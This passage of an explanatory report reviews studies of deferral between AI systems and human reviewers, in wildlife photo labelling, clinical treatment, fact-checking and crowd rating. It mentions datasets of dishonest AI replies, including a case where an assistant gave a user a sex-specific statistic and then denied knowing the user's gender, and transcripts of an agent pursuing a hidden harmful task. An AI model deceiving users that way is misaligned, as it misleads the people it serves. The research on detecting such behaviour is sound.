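People were right on 58.4% of pictures with no message and 61.9% of those with only the note. Showing the AI's guess lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the guess was wrong and came without the note, people were right only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

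Compared with no message, a correct guess from the AI raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The gains from correct guesses didn't make up for the losses from wrong ones because most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so few had a wrong answer to change. When the AI was wrong, more people started with the correct answer and could be persuaded to abandon it.

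Bondi and colleagues suspect the note helped because people took it as a sign that the picture was hard and concentrated more. They didn't record how long people took, which would have been one way to check. They also doubt that the result will hold for other tasks, though the note helped both wildlife experts they tested.

They overestimate the time saved. They say that reviewing only the deferred pictures would take at most three hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all 109,000. That total is based on ten seconds per picture, but they estimate that the easy ones take about one second. On that basis, the full job would take about 33 hours, and deferral would save 30 hours rather than 300.

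In medicine, the same kind of note had a worse effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients described in written cases. All the patients were struggling to breathe, and each could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI scored each condition separately.

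The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's scores. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was wrong, and of a few that were right. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI deferred or would have deferred:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
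|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's scores shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the absence of an AI result for pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. The scores still shown for other conditions may also have drawn their attention. The Serengeti pictures involved only one question, so a deferral left no other AI output to look at.

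Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues present this comparison as exploratory, and the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

These two experiments suggest that people judge a deferred case differently than they would without the AI. Simulations of deferral, including those for breast screening, usually assume no such difference, so they could make a deferral rule look better or worse than it would be in use, depending on the task.

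### Results on other kinds of task

Fact-checking turned out to be a favourable case for human-AI complementarity. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some were about graduate-level science, long reading passages, or transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini, and the people were about 420 crowd workers.

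On the 952 questions used for the final test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the crowd's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best deferral rules reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the researchers estimated that they had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result can't show whether the rules help.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which left little room for people to improve on the AI. The AI's low confidence was also a poor guide to those questions. On the 122 test questions chosen for low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the unaided majority 35.2%. By the formula above, sending all 122 to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

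Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

#### A larger opportunity, mostly missed

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a study in which 416 crowd workers rated 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items covered cultural knowledge, dishonest AI replies, unsafe instructions to household robots and other material relevant to checking AI systems.

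Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the items, and the majority of three people was right on 62.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, which is 12.7 percentage points more than the AI alone. Most employers would probably have less room for improvement, because the researchers looked for tasks on which an AI scored below 70%.

People were also more useful than another AI as a second opinion. On seven of the eight datasets, they corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

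Shi and colleagues then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with an AI. For each, they used the test results to pick the best of several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even with that advantage, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

There were some modest successes despite the average result. One simple rule compared how strongly Sonnet's repeated answers agreed with each other to how strongly the three unaided people agreed, and used the answer from whichever side agreed more. It scored 67.9% over all the held-out items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That gain is probably real, but it is only about one percentage point out of a possible 12.

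AI assistance reduced the opportunity further. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. For others, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions to work through and filled in its own answers where it was confident.

| | Accuracy on all items | Share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
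| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

With the candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7%, although average accuracy hardly changed.

Offering alternatives didn't get people to use them. On the dataset of dishonest AI replies, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time.

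In one of these conversations, an AI assistant gave a user a statistic that applied only if the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who reviewed the conversation without help spotted the deception. Sonnet's preferred answer was "honest", and its alternative was the correct answer, "deceptive". Two of the three people who saw both answers chose "honest".

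These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the researchers collected data on each arrangement in a separate study and can't show that they assigned people at random. On factual questions, the assistants also worked without web search, while the AI answers used for scoring came from models that had it. Some of the harm may have come from poor assistants rather than from assistance itself.

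### Why confidence missed the useful items

A confidence threshold fails if the AI gives its mistakes high confidence scores. On the deception transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study, every confidence measure performed no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), so recalibrating the scores couldn't help.

Some of that failure may come from the labels used for scoring. In one set of transcripts, an AI agent had a hidden harmful task, and the researchers labelled its behaviour deceptive only if it completed that task. An AI checker that confidently spotted a failed attempt would have been marked wrong. Shi and colleagues reread one transcript from the same source and found this kind of problem with its label.

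Repeating the question doesn't expose an error that the AI makes every time. On unsafe instructions to household robots, the rule prevented 39 corrections that people would have made, because it favoured the AI in a tie and Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time.

Even when an AI's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors, a person won't necessarily do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items on which Sonnet's five answers were split and only one of Sonnet and the crowd was right. The crowd was right on 33 of the cultural knowledge items and Sonnet on 17, but on reasoning puzzles the crowd was right on 11 and Sonnet on 17. Sending both kinds of item to people under a single threshold would therefore raise accuracy on cultural knowledge and lower it on reasoning puzzles.

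Learning to defer is meant to solve this by predicting whether the person or the AI will be right. Shi and colleagues trained a deferral system on 794 questions, using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the AI. The system sent 95.8% of the test questions to people and didn't consistently beat the better of the two sources. They also had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide who should answer, using written descriptions of what people did well in Xu and colleagues' data. This method did no better, which suggests that the patterns from one set of tasks don't carry over to another.

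Jain and colleagues had the advantage of studying a single task. Low confidence meant much the same thing from one sentence to the next, and people happened to be better than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. A bank or hospital that wants to use a confidence threshold would have to check that both are true of its own cases and staff.

### What crowd workers can show about experts

Crowd workers are cheap enough that a study can test ten arrangements at once, which no hospital could do with radiologists. Experiments with crowd workers are most informative about how people respond to an AI's answer, because radiologists and physicians with AI training have also followed wrong AI advice.

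The fact-checkers are a poor guide to how much an expert could add. Xu and colleagues note that their results might be very different with specialists, especially on the science questions. An expert would presumably correct more of the AI's mistakes, but could still share some of them. A radiologist and an AI, for example, may be misled by the same patch on an X-ray.

Most of these crowd results also depend on several people voting, while a patient's or loan applicant's case usually gets one reviewer. In the repeat of Jain and colleagues' experiment, a typical individual was right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences when given evidence, compared with 84.5% for the majority vote. With one such person per sentence, the combined system would have been about 89.8% accurate instead of 91.3%, for roughly a fifth of the work.
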